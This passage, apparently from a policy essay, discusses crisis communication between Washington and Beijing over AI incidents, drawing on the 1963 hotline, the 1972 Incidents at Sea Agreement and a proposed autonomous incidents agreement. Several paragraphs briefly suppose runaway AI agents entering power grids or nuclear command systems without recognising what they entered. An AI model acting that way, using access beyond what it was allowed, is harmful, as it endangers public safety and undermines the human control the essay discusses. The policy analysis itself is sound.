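Who answers also matters. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes earlier AI talks in which the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The science and industry ministries and the internet regulator were among the agencies supporting the Chinese side. It makes sense to ask these officials about a runaway AI agent, but they may not be the ones who watch for missiles.

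Norway had this problem in January 1995. It told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the notice did not reach the crews of Russia's warning radars. The radars detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on before officers determined that the rocket was flying away from Russia. A message about an AI agent in the power supply of a Chinese missile base would likewise have to reach the base's commanders quickly.

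### Hotlines and rules of behaviour

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 in response to the Cuban missile crisis, when some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took half a day to arrive. The hotline carried text by teleprinter instead of voice. Each side wrote in its own language, which left translation to the receiver and gave leaders time to think before they replied. Operators at both ends tested the line around the clock, so each government knew that the line worked and who would receive its messages.

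A hotline of this kind is too slow for much discussion during a seven-minute missile warning. It is better suited to an intrusion that unfolds over several days, provided someone knows enough about it to send a message.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 changed behaviour before a crisis began. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other and sometimes collided. Under the agreement, crews could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and had to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close by. The two navies met every year to review complaints. A captain could see whether the other ship had broken a rule, so the agreement needed no inspectors. The agreement also made dangerous behaviour a clearer warning. Because crews had agreed not to aim guns for show, a captain who saw a gun turning towards him had better reason to worry.

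Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement in 2021, modelled on the 1972 agreement. It would set expectations for how drones and other autonomous vehicles behave near each other. For example, two navies might agree that their uncrewed boats will keep 500 metres apart, show a particular light when no person is steering, and never respond to a collision with force. Software could follow such rules more consistently than a tired captain. If a boat broke them, the other navy could ask whether it had malfunctioned before assuming an attack.

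This approach suits boats better than AI agents on a network. A sailor can see a boat and measure its distance, while an agent may leave little evidence of who runs it. Two governments could agree to keep agents out of certain systems, such as those that carry launch orders, but listing those systems would show an attacker where to look. They could instead agree to a general ban on intrusions into nuclear command, although a company's agents might break it without recognising what they had entered.

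### Reasons to doubt the agreements

Lines between Washington and Beijing have gone unanswered during crises. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in April 2001, American officials struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority in China. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US Secretary of Defense. Some Chinese strategists also object that better crisis communication helps American forces operate near China with less fear of the consequences.

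An unanswered call can also do harm, because Washington might read silence as preparation for war when Chinese officials are only waiting for instructions. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation brief published before the September summit, Harding (2026) argued that the summit should be judged by whether the two sides carried out their commitments, not by how many they announced. A fair early test of the incident channel would be whether both sides answer a routine message at three in the morning.

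Pledges of human control are harder to verify. Inspectors could count Pershing missiles and watch crews destroy them. An inspector in a launch centre might see an officer at every console and find nothing wrong with the software, but engineers could install a different version that night. Threats of punishment can do little to enforce a promise when violations are so hard to detect. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted in The Straits Times, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

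A promise that nobody can verify may still hold if both sides would keep it anyway. An American president whose submarines are safe from attack has little reason to let software start a nuclear war, and Xi probably doesn't want to give up that decision to software. The promise can also help officers refuse when a contractor or an anxious superior proposes more automation. But it changes behavior least where governments already agree with it, and the Lima statement does not bind North Korea, which Horowitz expects to be among the states most tempted to automate.

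Finally, the recipient may not believe a warning. An attacker trying to gain a few hours might also tell China that a company's agents have entered its power grid and that it should stay calm. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before their first AI crisis. If Washington had reported 20 minor incidents over several years, all of them accurately, Beijing would have some reason to believe the next report. But a government planning an attack could use years of honest reports as cover for a false one, much as Egypt used military exercises as cover for its attack in 1973.
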